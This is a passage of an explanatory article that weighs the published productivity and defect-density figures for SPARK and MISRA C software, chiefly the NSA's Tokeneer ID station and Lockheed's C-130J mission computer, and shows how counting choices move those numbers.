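# How reliable are the published cost and defect figures for SPARK and MISRA C projects?

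## SPARK, MISRA C and how defect density and cost are counted

SPARK is a programming language for software that must not fail, such as the code in aircraft, railways and air traffic control. It is a subset of the older language Ada, with added contracts that state what the code is meant to do, and it is designed so that tools can prove properties of a program without running it. MISRA C is a set of rules for writing C, the most common language for the small computers inside cars and machines. The British motor industry produced the first edition in 1998, and aerospace, rail and medical engineers now follow the rules too. Both are based on the idea that programmers make fewer mistakes when they give up the riskier parts of a language, and that tools find more of the mistakes that remain.

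Promoters of SPARK and MISRA C publish figures for their benefits. *Correctness By Construction* (Amey, 2002) describes an aircraft project with a tenfold gain in code quality, a fourfold gain in productivity and 80% lower costs for formal testing. Other projects report no defects. These figures are ratios or counts, so they depend on what people chose to include.

### What SPARK and MISRA C restrict

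SPARK leaves out features of Ada that make a program hard to reason about. *Applying SPARK in Practice*, a chapter of the user guide from the tool maker AdaCore, gives the main restrictions. An ordinary function may compute a value but may not change anything else. Pointers, which hold memory addresses, must follow an ownership policy that stops two names from altering the same piece of memory. Tasks that run at the same time must follow one of two restricted patterns. Programmers can then attach contracts to each routine, stating which data it may touch, what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. In 2002 SPARK was a smaller language, without recursion (routines that call themselves) or memory allocated while the program runs, so figures from that time describe a somewhat different language from today's SPARK.

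C needs restricting for a different reason. Its standard leaves some operations undefined, such as reading a variable before it has a value, and a compiler may do anything with them. *The MISRA C Coding Standard and its Role in the Development* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2018) attributes this to the wish for fast programs and simple compilers on almost any processor. MISRA C bans the dangerous undefined cases, limits code whose meaning varies between compilers, and restricts features that programmers easily misread. For example, it forbids recursion and pointer arithmetic that runs past the end of an array.

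The rules come in three grades. Programmers must always obey mandatory rules, may break required rules if they record and justify a formal deviation, and should follow advisory rules as far as is practical. Converting a number into a memory address breaks an advisory rule, but programs that control hardware often have to do it. A violation is therefore not necessarily an error, and a project that complies with MISRA C may contain many documented violations. The list has also grown. MISRA's *Frequently asked questions* lists six editions and revisions between 1998 and March 2025, and *Astrée and RuleChecker release 25.04* (2025), from AbsInt, which makes checking tools, counts 223 rules in the newest.

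### Following rules, flow analysis and proof

The function below, adapted from an example by Amey, decides whether a cockpit alarm bell should ring. The bell should ring for a warning or a caution, but not for an advisory message.

```ada
function Sound_Bell (Level : Alert) return Boolean is
   Ring : Boolean;            -- no value yet
begin
   if Level = Advisory then
      Ring := False;
   elsif Level = Warning then
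      Ring := True;
   end if;                    -- Caution: neither branch runs
   return Ring;
end Sound_Bell;
```

When the alert is a caution, the function returns whatever happened to be in memory. Most leftover values count as "true", which is the right answer here, so the function nearly always works. Amey reports that a week of ordinary testing failed to find a real fault of this type. Engineers then converted the module to SPARK and found the fault in 20 minutes.

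Following rules is the weakest of three forms of assurance. Many rules concern only the form of the code, and a tool can check those completely. Others depend on what happens when the program runs. In *Coding Guidelines and Undecidability*, Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2022) count 37 rules that are undecidable, which means no algorithm can correctly determine compliance for every program, among the 158 in one revision of MISRA C:2012. The rule against reading unset variables is one of the 37. A tool checking an undecidable rule must either miss some violations or raise some false alarms, so two projects that both report compliance may have had quite different checks. A simpler, stricter rule that every variable must be given a value when it is declared avoids this problem.

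Flow analysis goes further by following every path through a routine to check that variables have a value before they are used and that data moves only as the programmer declared. For the function above, SPARK's flow analysis reports that `Ring` may be undefined at the `return` line, before anyone compiles or tests the code.

Proof is stronger still, because it is a machine-checked argument that a property holds for every possible input. SPARK users most often prove the absence of run-time errors such as numeric overflow, division by zero and reading outside an array. They can also prove that a routine does what its contract states.

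If a programmer carelessly repairs the function by setting `Ring` to false at the declaration, the code obeys the rule, flow analysis finds nothing wrong, and no run-time error is possible. But the bell stays silent for every caution. Only trying to prove a contract that requires the bell to ring for both warnings and cautions would expose the mistake. It would go undetected if the contract's author had also forgotten cautions.

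AdaCore's guide divides SPARK use into five levels. Stone means only that the code obeys the subset's rules, and Bronze adds flow analysis. Silver adds proof that run-time errors cannot occur, apart from running out of memory. Gold adds proof of selected key properties, and Platinum adds proof of the full requirements, which the guide calls seldom applicable because of its cost. Even at Silver, the guarantee does not cover routines the programmer has told the tool to skip. Older projects varied in the same way. A draft annex on SPARK by the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2010) lists the subset checks and flow analysis as mandatory and proof as optional. A system described as "developed in SPARK" may therefore have had nothing proved about it.

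### The certification standards

Many of the best-known projects had to satisfy an outside standard, which set how much testing or review they received. DO-178B was the main standard for software in civil aircraft until DO-178C succeeded it in 2011. It sorts software by the worst consequence of a failure:

- Level A: the aircraft could not continue to fly or land safely.
- Level B: a hazardous failure, with a large loss of safety margin or serious injuries.
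- Level C: a major failure.
- Level D: a minor one.
- Level E: no effect on safety.

Level A requires the strictest test coverage, called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. A decision is a point where the program chooses between branches, and a condition is one of the true-or-false parts of a decision. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For the decision "A and B", three tests are enough: both true, only A false, and only B false. Level B requires only that every decision come out both ways, and Level C that every statement run at least once. Amey repeats a common estimate that Level A software costs five times as much to develop as non-critical software, with much of the increase due to the coverage tests.

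High coverage does not guarantee that tests will find a defect. Three tests of the bell function, one for each kind of alert, achieve full MC/DC coverage, yet all three pass whenever the leftover memory happens to read as "true".

The Common Criteria, an international scheme for judging the security of computer products, use evaluation assurance levels from EAL1 to EAL7. At EAL5 the developer must describe the design in a structured, partly formal notation, and independent evaluators test whether the product resists a moderately capable attacker. The level reflects how thoroughly the product was examined rather than how many defects it has, so a product can reach EAL5 with defects still in it.

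### Who publishes the figures

Most of the numbers come from people with a stake in them. *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (Jones and Thomas, 2020) covers SPARK's history, and Martyn Thomas co-founded Praxis, the British software company behind many of the figures. A team under Bernard Carré at Southampton devised SPARK in the 1980s. Carré later sold the resulting company to Praxis, which used the language on its own contracts and sold the tools. Altran took over that part of Praxis, and Capgemini later bought Altran. Amey worked for Praxis and was a principal author of its SPARK checking tool. AdaCore, which sells Ada tools, now develops SPARK.

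For MISRA C, vendors of analysis tools such as AbsInt and BUGSENG play a similar part. All three writers of the two MISRA papers above are from BUGSENG, and one also sits on the MISRA C Working Group. Customers such as the aircraft maker Lockheed publish results too, but few independent researchers do. Jones and Thomas mention one case in which Praxis, with the agreement of the air traffic service NATS, gave two academics access to the code and records of an air traffic information system. The academics concluded, with many reservations, that formal methods can contribute to very reliable code.

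A commercial interest affects which numbers are published, though it does not make a number false. *A Rigorous Framework for Software Measurement*, a set of notes from 1999 on software metrics, observes that companies are extremely reluctant to publish their own defect densities, and that the few published figures mostly describe anonymous firms in a way that outsiders cannot check. Reported projects may differ from unreported ones, a distortion known as a selection effect.

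### Defects found and defects present

Two formulas underlie most of the claims:

**defect density = defects found ÷ thousands of lines of code**

**productivity = delivered lines of code ÷ person-days of effort**

The word "found" matters a great deal. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives the relation that links it to what a buyer wants to know:

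**defects found = defects present × share detected**

Only the defects found can be counted directly. As *Facing the Facts* (2008) points out, nobody knows how many defects went into a program; one can only estimate the number from past experience or benchmarks. A low defect density may therefore mean that the code is good or that people did not look very hard.

Suppose a program of 10,000 lines contains 20 defects at delivery, or 2 per thousand lines. A reviewer who spends a week on it finds 5% of them, which is one defect, or 0.1 per thousand lines. A reviewer who examines it for much longer finds half of them, which is ten defects, or 1 per thousand lines. The first figure is ten times lower, although the code is the same.

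*A model and sensitivity analysis of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) models the chance of missing a defect as falling exponentially as effort rises. If each week of searching finds 5% of the remaining defects, the share detected after *t* weeks is 1 − 0.95^*t*, and finding half of them takes about 13.5 weeks. Real searches probably slow down faster, since the easy defects are found first. Some techniques do not improve with effort. For example, rerunning a tool that looks for fixed patterns will never find a defect outside those patterns.

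The same arithmetic applies to reports of zero defects, such as the one for Tokeneer, an access-control system that Praxis built for the US National Security Agency. If the one-week reviewer has an independent 5% chance of finding each of the 20 defects, the chance of finding none, and so truthfully reporting zero, is 0.95^20, or about 36%. A report of zero is informative only alongside some evidence of how many defects the search would have caught if they were there.

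### Choices that move a figure

Defect density and productivity both depend on how lines of code are counted. A programmer can spread one instruction over several lines or put several on one line, and a counter may include or leave out comments and data declarations. *Software Quality Metrics Overview*, a textbook chapter by Kan, cites differences of up to 500% between counts of physical lines and counts of instructions. SPARK contracts, which were originally special comments and are now part of the language, can take up more space than the instructions in heavily proved code. If a program has 10,000 lines of instructions, 5,000 lines of contracts and 10 known defects, its density is 1 defect per thousand lines without the contracts and 0.67 with them. Counting the contracts also raises measured productivity by half for the same work.

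**Productivity figures depend on which activities count as effort.** If coding those 10,000 lines took 250 person-days, productivity is 40 lines a day. If requirements, specification, review, testing and management bring the total to 1,000 person-days, it is 10. This matters especially for SPARK, because its users move effort from testing to specification, and a figure for coding alone or testing alone doesn't show the net effect. If testing used to take half the budget, an 80% cut in testing cost reduces the whole budget by 40%, and by less once the extra specification work is counted. Comparisons between languages are even less reliable, because a language that needs more lines for the same job will look more productive. Kan quotes the software economist Capers Jones, who thinks that using lines of code to compare productivity across languages over a whole project should be called "professional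 malpractice".

Organisations differ in what they count as a defect. Some count only failures, which are occasions when the running system did something wrong. Others count faults, which are mistakes in the code that may never cause a failure. The widest term, anomaly, can cover anything from a dangerous fault to a misspelt comment. *Recording problems (incident count metrics)*, from the same set of notes on metrics, warns that comparing faults per thousand lines with a competitor's figure may be impossible unless both mean the same thing by "fault". For the same program, the number of anomalies an analysis tool lists and the number of crashes users report could differ a hundredfold.

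Defect density depends on when counting starts and stops. In the 22,444-line company program described in *Algorithm-driven Development* (2026), testers found 110 defects before release, or 4.90 per thousand lines. Two more were found after release, or 0.089 per thousand lines, a 55-fold difference. The paper compares both densities with an average of 5.9 for Java projects, taken from a survey that did not consistently record whether defects were found in testing or in use after release. The comparison with 0.089 could therefore be fair or almost meaningless. The length of the counting period also matters. In Kan's experience, it takes about four years after release to find 95% of the defects in an operating system, and about two years to find most of those in an application.

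The number of defects found after release depends as much on use as on time since release. *A Rigorous Framework for Software Measurement* cites a Hewlett-Packard report of several systems that had no defects after release and had never been used.

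## The Tokeneer project and its zero-defect figure

The best-known report of zero defects in SPARK code comes from the Tokeneer project. The US National Security Agency (NSA) built the original system for research on smart cards and fingerprint checks. It then hired Praxis to rebuild one component, the ID station, as a test of whether a contractor could meet the EAL5 security level at a reasonable cost. Praxis finished the work in 2003.

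The ID station controls the door of a secure room. A user inserts a smart card, and the station checks the certificates on it, compares the user's fingerprint with the one recorded on the card, and unlocks the door. It also writes a short-lived certificate to the card, which lets the user log in to the workstations inside. Administrators can override the lock, copy out the log and change settings such as opening hours.

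SPRE, a consultancy in New Mexico, wrote programs that simulated the door, card reader, fingerprint reader, display and alarm. Praxis's software in England exchanged messages with these programs over the internet. The project also simulated the fingerprint matching and the cryptography.

Praxis's engineers wrote a 100-page specification in Z, a mathematical notation, and then a more detailed design in the same notation. They coded the core of the station in SPARK and proved some of its security properties. They wrote the support software, which connects the core to the simulated devices, in ordinary Ada, without the full process. Partway through, the NSA changed a requirement to test how well the process handled changes.

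Barnes, Chapman and colleagues (2006), in *Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software*, published the project's figures. All six had taken part in it, for the developer, the customer or the tester. Three Praxis engineers, working part-time, delivered 9,939 lines of SPARK and 3,697 lines of supporting Ada in 260 person-days:

| Activity | Person-days | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Project management | 28.6 | 11% |
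| Requirements | 26.0 | 10% |
| Specification | 31.2 | 12% |
| Design of the core | 39.0 | 15% |
| Code and proof of the core | 75.4 | 29% |
| System test | 10.4 | 4% |
| Support software and integration | 41.6 | 16% |
| Acceptance | 7.8 | 3% |
| Total | 260.0 | 100% |

### Recomputing 38 lines a day

The published productivity of 38 lines a day is 9,939 ÷ 260. The 260 days include the time spent on the support software, but the 9,939 lines do not include the support software itself. In this respect the headline figure is too low. Other choices move it in both directions:

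| What goes into the figure | Lines | Person-days | Lines per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core lines, all effort (as published) | 9,939 | 260 | 38 |
| Core lines, without the support effort | 9,939 | 218 | 46 |
| Core and support lines, all effort | 13,636 | 260 | 52 |
| Core lines and SPARK contracts, all effort | 17,974 | 260 | 69 |
| Core lines, with system test raised to 25% of effort | 9,939 | 333 | 30 |

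Praxis also published a rate of 203 lines a day for coding the core. That rate implies about 49 days of work, but the effort table lists 75 days for code and proof together, so the rate apparently excludes proof.

The 25% in the last row is the share that Praxis's projects normally spend on system test. Tokeneer's 4% was low even for Praxis, and Barnes and colleagues suggest that a more representative figure would include SPRE's testing and the test environment it built. SPRE also wrote the security requirements that Praxis started from, and NSA staff reviewed the specification and the design. *Security by Construction* (Cooper, Widmaier and colleagues, 2004) lists eight part-time project members: three from Praxis, three from the NSA and two from SPRE. If the five from the NSA and SPRE had each worked as many days as the average Praxis engineer, the project would have taken about 693 person-days,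 at a rate of 14 lines a day.

Praxis also left some of the planned work undone. Barnes (2011) explains in *Experiences in the Industrial use of Formal Methods* that the project had a fixed time limit, and that the engineers estimated what it would have cost to complete the unfinished activities. *Industrial case study* (Croxford, 2006), a set of Praxis slides, mentions proofs for only a sample of the steps from specification to design, and for only some of the security properties. Barnes describes the 260 days as the work of three people over nine months. This seems to be a count of days worked, so it probably does not include the estimate for the unfinished activities.

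The software engineering professor Diomidis Spinellis, in *A Look at Zero-Defect Code*, objected that repetitive code inflates the figure. The program lists the names of 17 log files, which C or Java could generate in a couple of lines. It also uses a 21-line function to step to the next file and return to the first after the last, where most programmers would write a single expression. Ten of those 21 lines are comments, which the 9,939-line count excludes. The two examples come to roughly 35 lines of code, about a third of 1% of the core, so padding would have to occur throughout the program to change the result much.

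The choice of baseline for the 38 lines a day matters more. AdaCore's *NSA Releases Secure Software Project to Open Source Community* (2008), the press release for the published code, claimed lower costs per line than traditional methods. Barnes and colleagues make a similar claim, citing an article on the Team Software Process, another disciplined way of developing software, and an experiment with two contractors. The NSA's own average, reported in 1996, was seven to eight lines a day, so 38 is about five times as high.

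Uncounted work can hardly explain the whole gap. Tokeneer would have had to take about 1,325 person-days to match the agency's average of 7.5 lines a day, and even the 693-day guess leaves it nearly twice as productive as the average. But Praxis had an easier job than most contractors. It rebuilt a small component that the customer already understood, with no hardware to install and no users to support, while the agency's average presumably includes larger and messier projects. The figure of 38 lines a day is good evidence that a skilled team can specify, prove and test a small program without becoming slow. It is much weaker evidence that the method multiplied productivity by five, because nobody knows how fast the same three engineers would have built the station without SPARK.

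### The reliability test

SPRE tested the core independently. Its engineers sorted possible failures into critical, major and minor, and set a maximum failure rate for each. They listed eight modes of operation, including a normal day, a change of settings, a power cut and a set of rare but dangerous situations, such as someone asking to enter while the clocks go back at the end of summer time. For each mode they wrote an operational profile, a list of the operations that occur and how often. An automated system ran test cases at those frequencies and covered a simulated year in a couple of weeks.

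SPRE judged the results with a reliability demonstration chart, which plots the number of failures against cumulative processing time. Two sloping lines divide the chart into regions marked "reject", "continue" and "accept". Failures move the plot towards rejection, time without failures moves it towards acceptance, and testers continue until it crosses a line. SPRE set the lines to give a 10% risk of accepting a product that missed its target and a 10% risk of rejecting one that met it. The plot of minor failures reached the "accept" region, and the tests produced no major or critical failures. Barnes and colleagues conclude, with 90% confidence, that reliability exceeded .9999.

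A simpler calculation shows how much testing a claim like that takes. If the software fails in one run out of 10,000, the chance of *n* runs in a row without failure is 0.9999^*n*. A tester who sees no failures can claim .9999 with 90% confidence once that chance falls to 10%:

**n = ln 0.1 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 23,000 runs**

If two failures occur, the requirement rises to about 53,000 runs. Completing 23,000 runs in a simulated year takes 63 a day, which is plausible if a run is one person coming to the door. If a run is a whole day, a year without failures supports a reliability of only about .994. Barnes and colleagues do not give a unit for the .9999, so readers cannot tell how strong the claim is.

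The result also depends on which failures counted. SPRE sorted failures by whether they came from the hardware, the test environment or the software, and then ruled each software failure in or out of scope. A review board checked the sorting. Two minor failures stayed in scope, both omissions from the user manual. The testers ruled other failures out of scope, and Barnes and colleagues do not say how many there were or what happened in them. Excluding failures of the support software is reasonable for judging the SPARK core, but a customer who wants to know how often the door will malfunction needs the full list.

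Tests that follow an operational profile measure how often users will meet a failure, so they seldom exercise rare situations. A program can pass them and still have several defects, like those found in Tokeneer, in code that runs only when a disk is faulty or an administrator loads a strange file.

### From "zero code defects" to "zero defects"

Cooper and colleagues reported in 2004 that the project had found zero code defects and two defects in the user manual. In 2006, Barnes and colleagues listed zero defects per thousand lines after delivery among the key statistics, though they also pointed out that no amount of practical testing could show that the core had none. Croxford, whose slides from that year have "Zero defect secure software" in their title, equated zero defects with the absence of major and critical failures. When the NSA released the code in October 2008, Route Fifty's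 *NSA posts secrets to writing secure code* (2008) reported that the agency had shown how to develop code with zero defects. By then the project's own web page listed one defect, according to the copy Forno posted in *NSA Tokeneer (high-assurance computing)* (2008).

The evidence suggests that Tokeneer never went into operational use, although "since delivery" implies a period of use and some accounts report one. *Digiteo Seminar, Jim Woodcock, The Token Experiment* (2009), a talk notice from the French laboratory LRI, says the system went live in 2003, and another account says the NSA deployed it in 2004. But Barnes calls the project an experiment, and AdaCore's current project page, *Tokeneer*, calls it a research project. Barnes and colleagues put delivery and operational support outside the scope. The software that Praxis handed over communicated with simulated devices, so it couldn't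 have guarded a real door without new interfaces, and none of the builders describes anyone writing them. "Live" in these accounts probably just means delivered.

If so, no users could have run into defects between 2003 and 2008, as with the Hewlett-Packard systems that had no defects after release but were never used. Those years therefore add almost no evidence for the zero-defect figure, which rests on SPRE's two weeks of testing and Praxis's own checks.

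### Five defects after release

The public release changed this, because the NSA published the specification, design, code, proofs and tests together, and anyone could examine them. Barnes counts five defects in the core by 2011:

| Defect | How it came to light | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow while checking a settings file | Praxis re-analysed the code in August 2008, before the release | A bad file can stop the program, even with the door open |
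| "And" in place of "or" when deleting a log file | Spinellis read the code in October 2008 | The station can miss or forget a logging fault |
| Test of the wrong variable in a search for keys | The analysis tool CodePeer, August 2009 | Potentially insecure, effect unclear |
| Use of the wrong variable in a logging function | Warnings from a newer compiler | None in the present program |
| A branch that can never run | CodePeer, September 2009 | None |

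The overflow shows how a proof can be correct and still leave a gap. The settings file gives some times in seconds, which must be between 0 and 200, and the program converts them to tenths of a second. It multiplied by ten before checking the range. With 32-bit integers, any number above about 214 million overflows in the multiplication, and the program stops before it reaches the check. In 2003 the SPARK tools were poor at proving that arithmetic does not overflow, so the engineers had left overflow checks out of the proof. When they ran newer tools in 2008, one unproved condition led them to the mistake.

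Spinellis found the logging defect in less than an hour, in the second file he opened. The program has a variable that should become true, and stay true, whenever something goes wrong with the audit log. `OK` is true if the latest operation succeeded:

```ada
AuditSystemFault := AuditSystemFault or  not OK;   -- used elsewhere
AuditSystemFault := AuditSystemFault and not OK;   -- used after deleting a log file
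```

With "and", a successful deletion erases the record of an earlier fault, and a failed deletion goes unrecorded if nothing had gone wrong before. Spinellis was unsure this was a defect and hoped someone would prove him wrong, but Praxis later included it in its count. One quick find can be luck, so we can't use it to estimate how many more defects an hour's reading would turn up. It does show that a careful outsider could find in an hour a defect that the proofs, the code review and a simulated year of tests had missed.

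Barnes considers three of the five potential insecurities and explains what would have caught each. The newest SPARK tools, on their strictest settings, would have reported the overflow. Proving the remaining security properties would have exposed another, presumably the logging mistake, since one of those properties requires an alarm whenever the station loses audit data. Checking test coverage could have revealed the third. The wrong condition in the key search creates a branch that can never run, and a coverage report would have shown that no test reached it.

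This last point conflicts with the earlier account. Barnes and colleagues describe adding tests until they had executed every statement and both outcomes of every branch, and Croxford's slides repeat the claim of 100% coverage. In 2011 Barnes wrote that the team would ordinarily have collected coverage figures during these tests, which implies that it did not this time. The later account is more likely to be right, because no test can execute a branch that can never run.

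Jim Woodcock, a computer scientist at the University of York, and his colleagues looked for a different kind of problem. They wrote a second model of the requirements in a modelling language called Alloy and used it to generate tests in which exactly one condition for an operation was false. They then carried out the tests on the released simulator. The notice for the 2009 talk mentioned 12 "interesting" scenarios, and the team later counted nine anomalous behaviours.

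In one scenario a security officer tries to load new settings from a faulty disk. The station cannot read them and silently falls back on its default settings. The officer checks one value on the screen, which is the same in the new and default settings, and concludes that the change has worked. The default closing time has replaced the proper one, so staff can enter an hour late. SPRE had encountered this behaviour in 2003 and the project had closed the case as solved, but the behaviour remained. In another scenario the officer leaves an old settings file on the disk, and the station loads it instead of the new one.

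Woodcock's team still judged the station secure, because most of these accidents require a mistake by an administrator and are unlikely. The code mostly does what its specification requires, so by a strict definition the anomalies are omissions from the specification rather than code defects. A proof that the code meets its specification cannot find such omissions.

The defect density of the core therefore depends on when the count was made and which problems it included. It was 0 per thousand lines in 2006, 0.1 on the day of the release and 0.5 with all five defects. Counting only the three potential insecurities gives 0.3, and adding the nine anomalies to the five defects would give 1.4. AdaCore's current page and *Usability of AutoProof* (2016), a study of another verification tool, both list four defects. They may leave out the unreachable branch, which hardly counts as a mistake.

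Barnes argues, with good reason, that the project stood up well to intense scrutiny. Hundreds of people downloaded the archive, researchers tested new tools on it, and a decade of better analysis technology revealed five small mistakes, two of them harmless. This record would be stronger evidence if someone had put an ordinary program of the same size through the same scrutiny, but nobody has. Nor did anyone record how many hours people spent looking for defects, as opposed to using the code as an example. The 0.5 figure is a minimum, and the share of defects that the searches detected is unknown.

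### Later proofs and the 2018 re-verification

Other researchers checked the specification rather than the code. Cristiá and Rossi (2020), in *An Automatically Verified Prototype of the Tokeneer ID Station Specification*, translated the specification, which Praxis had proved by hand, into a language with an automatic prover. The prover proved all 523 conditions that the translation had to satisfy. These covered the rules that must always hold of the station's data and five of its six security properties. Praxis had never written the sixth in formal notation. Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues (2020), in *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM*, used a different prover to verify three security properties that the original documents had argued only semi-formally, after adding a few rules missing from the specification. So the original argument was incomplete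 in places, but the properties that the two teams checked did hold.

AdaCore's *Tokeneer Fully Verified with SPARK 2014* (2018) describes how the company's engineers moved the program to the current version of the language. At first the proof tool could not prove 234 checks. After some changes, 39 remained unproved, and the engineers justified each by hand.

When the tool cannot prove a check, the usual reason is that it lacks some piece of information. Most of the 39 unproved checks concern code that turns a value into text and joins it to other text, where the tool has to show that the result is not too long. For example, a programmer knows that the name of a log event has fewer than 20 characters, but the tool lacked this information, so it warned that the check might fail. The engineers marked the warning as a false alarm and wrote down why.

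The engineers removed many of the other warnings by giving the tool more information. From the rest of the program, the tool could not access the definitions of functions used in some contracts, so the engineers moved those definitions to where it could. Reviewers had earlier argued on paper that the count of log entries always matched the log files. The engineers wrote that rule into the program, and the tool checked it at every public routine that changes the files. AdaCore mentions no new defect in the program's behaviour.

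The 39 justifications still depend on human judgement, and a wrong one would hide a real fault. Similar decisions have hidden errors in Tokeneer before. The overflow was in a place where the engineers had left out a type of check, and the harmless mistake in the logging function was in code they had hidden from the SPARK tools because it used a feature outside the language.

AdaCore also planted four vulnerabilities in the program (an information leak, a back door, a buffer overflow and an implementation flaw), and its tools caught all four. The test shows that the tools can catch these kinds of fault when an engineer runs them on the whole program. Because AdaCore chose the faults itself, the test does not measure what share of a programmer's ordinary mistakes the tools would catch.

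## The C-130J mission computer and the tenfold error ratios

Tokeneer was a small experiment with simulated devices. The other project that SPARK's promoters often quote is the C-130J mission computer, a much larger program in operational use. Lockheed developed the C-130J during the 1990s from the Hercules, a military transport in production since 1955, keeping the airframe and replacing the engines, propellers and cockpit electronics. Lockheed paid for the development itself, so it had a strong reason to hold down the cost of certifying the new software.

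Amey's figures for testing costs, code quality and productivity come from the C-130J project. Praxis and Lockheed also claimed that the software cost half as much as non-critical software usually does, and that productivity rose fourfold again on a smaller aircraft, the C-27J. An analysis for the UK Ministry of Defence produced another well-known claim, that the SPARK code in the C-130J had a tenth of the errors of the Ada code, which had a tenth of the errors of the C code.

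### How Lockheed built the software

The mission computers gather data from the engines, radar, fuel system and other devices, and pass it to the displays and systems that need it. In a 1996 paper reprinted in Praxis Critical Systems' brochure *SPARK*, Martin Croxford of Praxis and James Sutton of Lockheed put this software at about 200,000 lines, including a backup program that runs on separate units. They explain that its functions were very numerous but independent of one another and simple to describe precisely. Engineers could therefore specify and check each function on its own, which is much easier than reasoning about one large program whose parts depend on each other.

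Lockheed's engineers wrote the requirements as tables that relate inputs to outputs. The table for the cockpit alarm bell has three rows, for warning, caution and advisory messages, and gives the correct state of the bell for each. A reader can see at once whether the rows cover every case. The designers then drew up templates for each kind of device, and programmers filled in the details, partly with automatic scripts. Chapman, who worked for Praxis, reports in *Industrial Experience with SPARK* that Lockheed wrote the core of the mission computer software, about 80% of it, in SPARK and ran flow analysis on it before final integration and testing.

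Lockheed came to SPARK late, after the UK Ministry of Defence chose to buy the aircraft partway through its design and asked for extensive static analysis (examining code without running it). Lockheed learned of SPARK when it approached several British firms that did this work, including Carré's company. According to the brochure, the late start allowed Lockheed to identify SPARK's benefits clearly. Lockheed could have compared the modules it wrote before and after the change, but the brochure gives only one example, the fault that a week of testing had failed to find.

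Chapman and Amey seem to describe the same fault with different numbers. Chapman reports 30 person-days of testing, some of it at night, compared with about one hour using the SPARK tool. Amey reports one week compared with 20 minutes. Both testing figures can be true if about six engineers spent that week on the fault. Lockheed wrote that it obtained such savings repeatedly, but neither Amey nor Chapman says how many times.

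Chapman explains that Lockheed used only the most basic flow analysis before its coverage testing, and that the proof work came later, in the UK. Readers of the 1996 paper could easily mistake proof for the source of the savings, because the paper also describes proving that the code meets its requirement tables. The C-130J testing figures are evidence about Bronze, the second of the five levels in AdaCore's guide.

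### The 80% saving on testing

Flow analysis can plausibly save a lot of testing. MC/DC tests for Level A software often need the real target computer, and engineers queue for it because a project usually has only one or two. When a test exposes a fault, a programmer corrects the code and testing starts again, sometimes for the whole program. In a hypothetical project where a full round of tests costs $1 million, needing one round instead of the usual five would save 80%. Lockheed did not publish its number of rounds, but Croxford and Sutton report that the expensive tests usually needed to run only once.

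Other parts of Lockheed's method also cut the cost. Engineers could generate test cases directly from the requirement tables, which would have saved money in any language. Chapman writes that "SPARK cannot take all the credit for this" and also credits the formal requirements and the maturity of Lockheed's development process. The 1996 paper attributes the success to decisions about architecture, requirements, design rules and language rather than to any single method or tool.

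Lockheed and Chapman measure the saving against different baselines. Praxis quotes Lockheed as saying that testing for the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), costs "less than a fifth of the normal cost in industry". Lockheed's sentence is in the present tense, so the testing was still going on when Lockheed wrote it. Chapman reports an 80% saving in the budget expected for MC/DC testing, but a company's own budget may be far from the industry's normal cost. Neither account gives an amount in dollars or hours, or subtracts what Lockheed spent on the tables, the templates and the analysis.

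### How the wording widened

The 1996 paper contains no measured saving or defect rate. Most of the numbers date from 2000, when Chapman's paper appeared and Sutton gave a workshop at a conference on Ada. Amey's article of 2002 and the Praxis brochure both take their list of benefits from the workshop. The same results appear in narrower and wider forms:

| Subject | Narrowest wording | Widest wording |
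|---|---|---|
| Testing | 80% saved on the expected MC/DC budget (Chapman) | 80% cut in formal FAA test costs (Amey) |
| Errors | Under a tenth of the expected fault density in code reaching MC/DC testing (Chapman) | Code quality ten times better than industry norms for Level A (workshop) |
| Productivity | Four times that of "previous comparable programs" (workshop) | Four times, with no baseline (seminar slide) |
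| C-27J | A further fourfold gain, with reuse and process maturity (Amey) | Sixteenfold overall (Praxis brochure) |

The change in the row on errors matters most. Chapman describes the code as it entered MC/DC testing. Flow analysis had already removed many faults, so a low count shows that Lockheed caught errors early, which saves money. It does not show how many errors remained in the finished aircraft, although the phrase "code quality" suggests that it does. A university seminar slide that repeats Amey's claims shortens this one further, to a tenth of the average bugs found in FAA testing. Neither Chapman nor Amey says what the industry norm was or how anyone measured it.

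Amey keeps some of the qualifications. He writes that Lockheed succeeded because it had a strong process that emphasized requirements, and he calls SPARK's role in that process crucial. But he also asks how SPARK helped to cut test costs by 80%, and in answer he describes only the errors that SPARK kept out of testing.

### Checking the cost claims against one another

Amey's article allows a rough consistency check, because it repeats the estimate that Level A software costs five times as much as non-critical software. If a given amount of non-critical code costs 100 units, the claims imply the following costs for Level A code of the same size:

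| Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|
| Typical Level A code, at five times the non-critical cost | 500 |
| The same, after saving 80% of everything that Level A adds | 180 |
| The same, at four times the typical productivity | 125 |
| Lockheed's claim of half the non-critical cost | 50 |

Even if Lockheed had eliminated every extra cost of Level A, its software would have cost 100, the same as ordinary code. Getting down to 50 also required cheaper specification, design and coding. SPARK probably did not make coding cheaper, since Lockheed reported that programmers wrote SPARK at nearly the usual rate for Ada. Templates are a better explanation, because they let programmers produce many similar pieces of code quickly, which lowers the cost per line in any language.

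The fourfold and half-cost claims are consistent only if the "previous comparable programs" cost about 200 units, well below the usual cost of Level A software. Perhaps those programs did not have to meet Level A, or perhaps Lockheed's costs were already lower than most. The claims may also count different activities. Without a list of the earlier programs, nobody outside Lockheed can tell which explanation is right.

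The C-27J claim has a simpler problem. If a share *r* of the delivered code is reused and costs nothing, and the programmers write the rest at their old speed, measured productivity rises by this factor:

**gain = 1 ÷ (1 − r)**

Reusing 75% of the code gives a fourfold gain by itself. By 2000 Lockheed was typically carrying over more than 90% of the code from one version of the C-130J to the next. It had not yet measured reuse on the C-27J, but expected it to be about as high. Reusing 90% would give a tenfold gain if reused code needed no further work, but in practice engineers must still adapt and retest it. Reuse could therefore account for all of the reported fourfold gain. The brochure mentions "some code re-use" and then multiplies the two fourfold gains to reach sixteen. A buyer starting a new program in SPARK would have no such code to reuse.

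### The Ministry of Defence analysis

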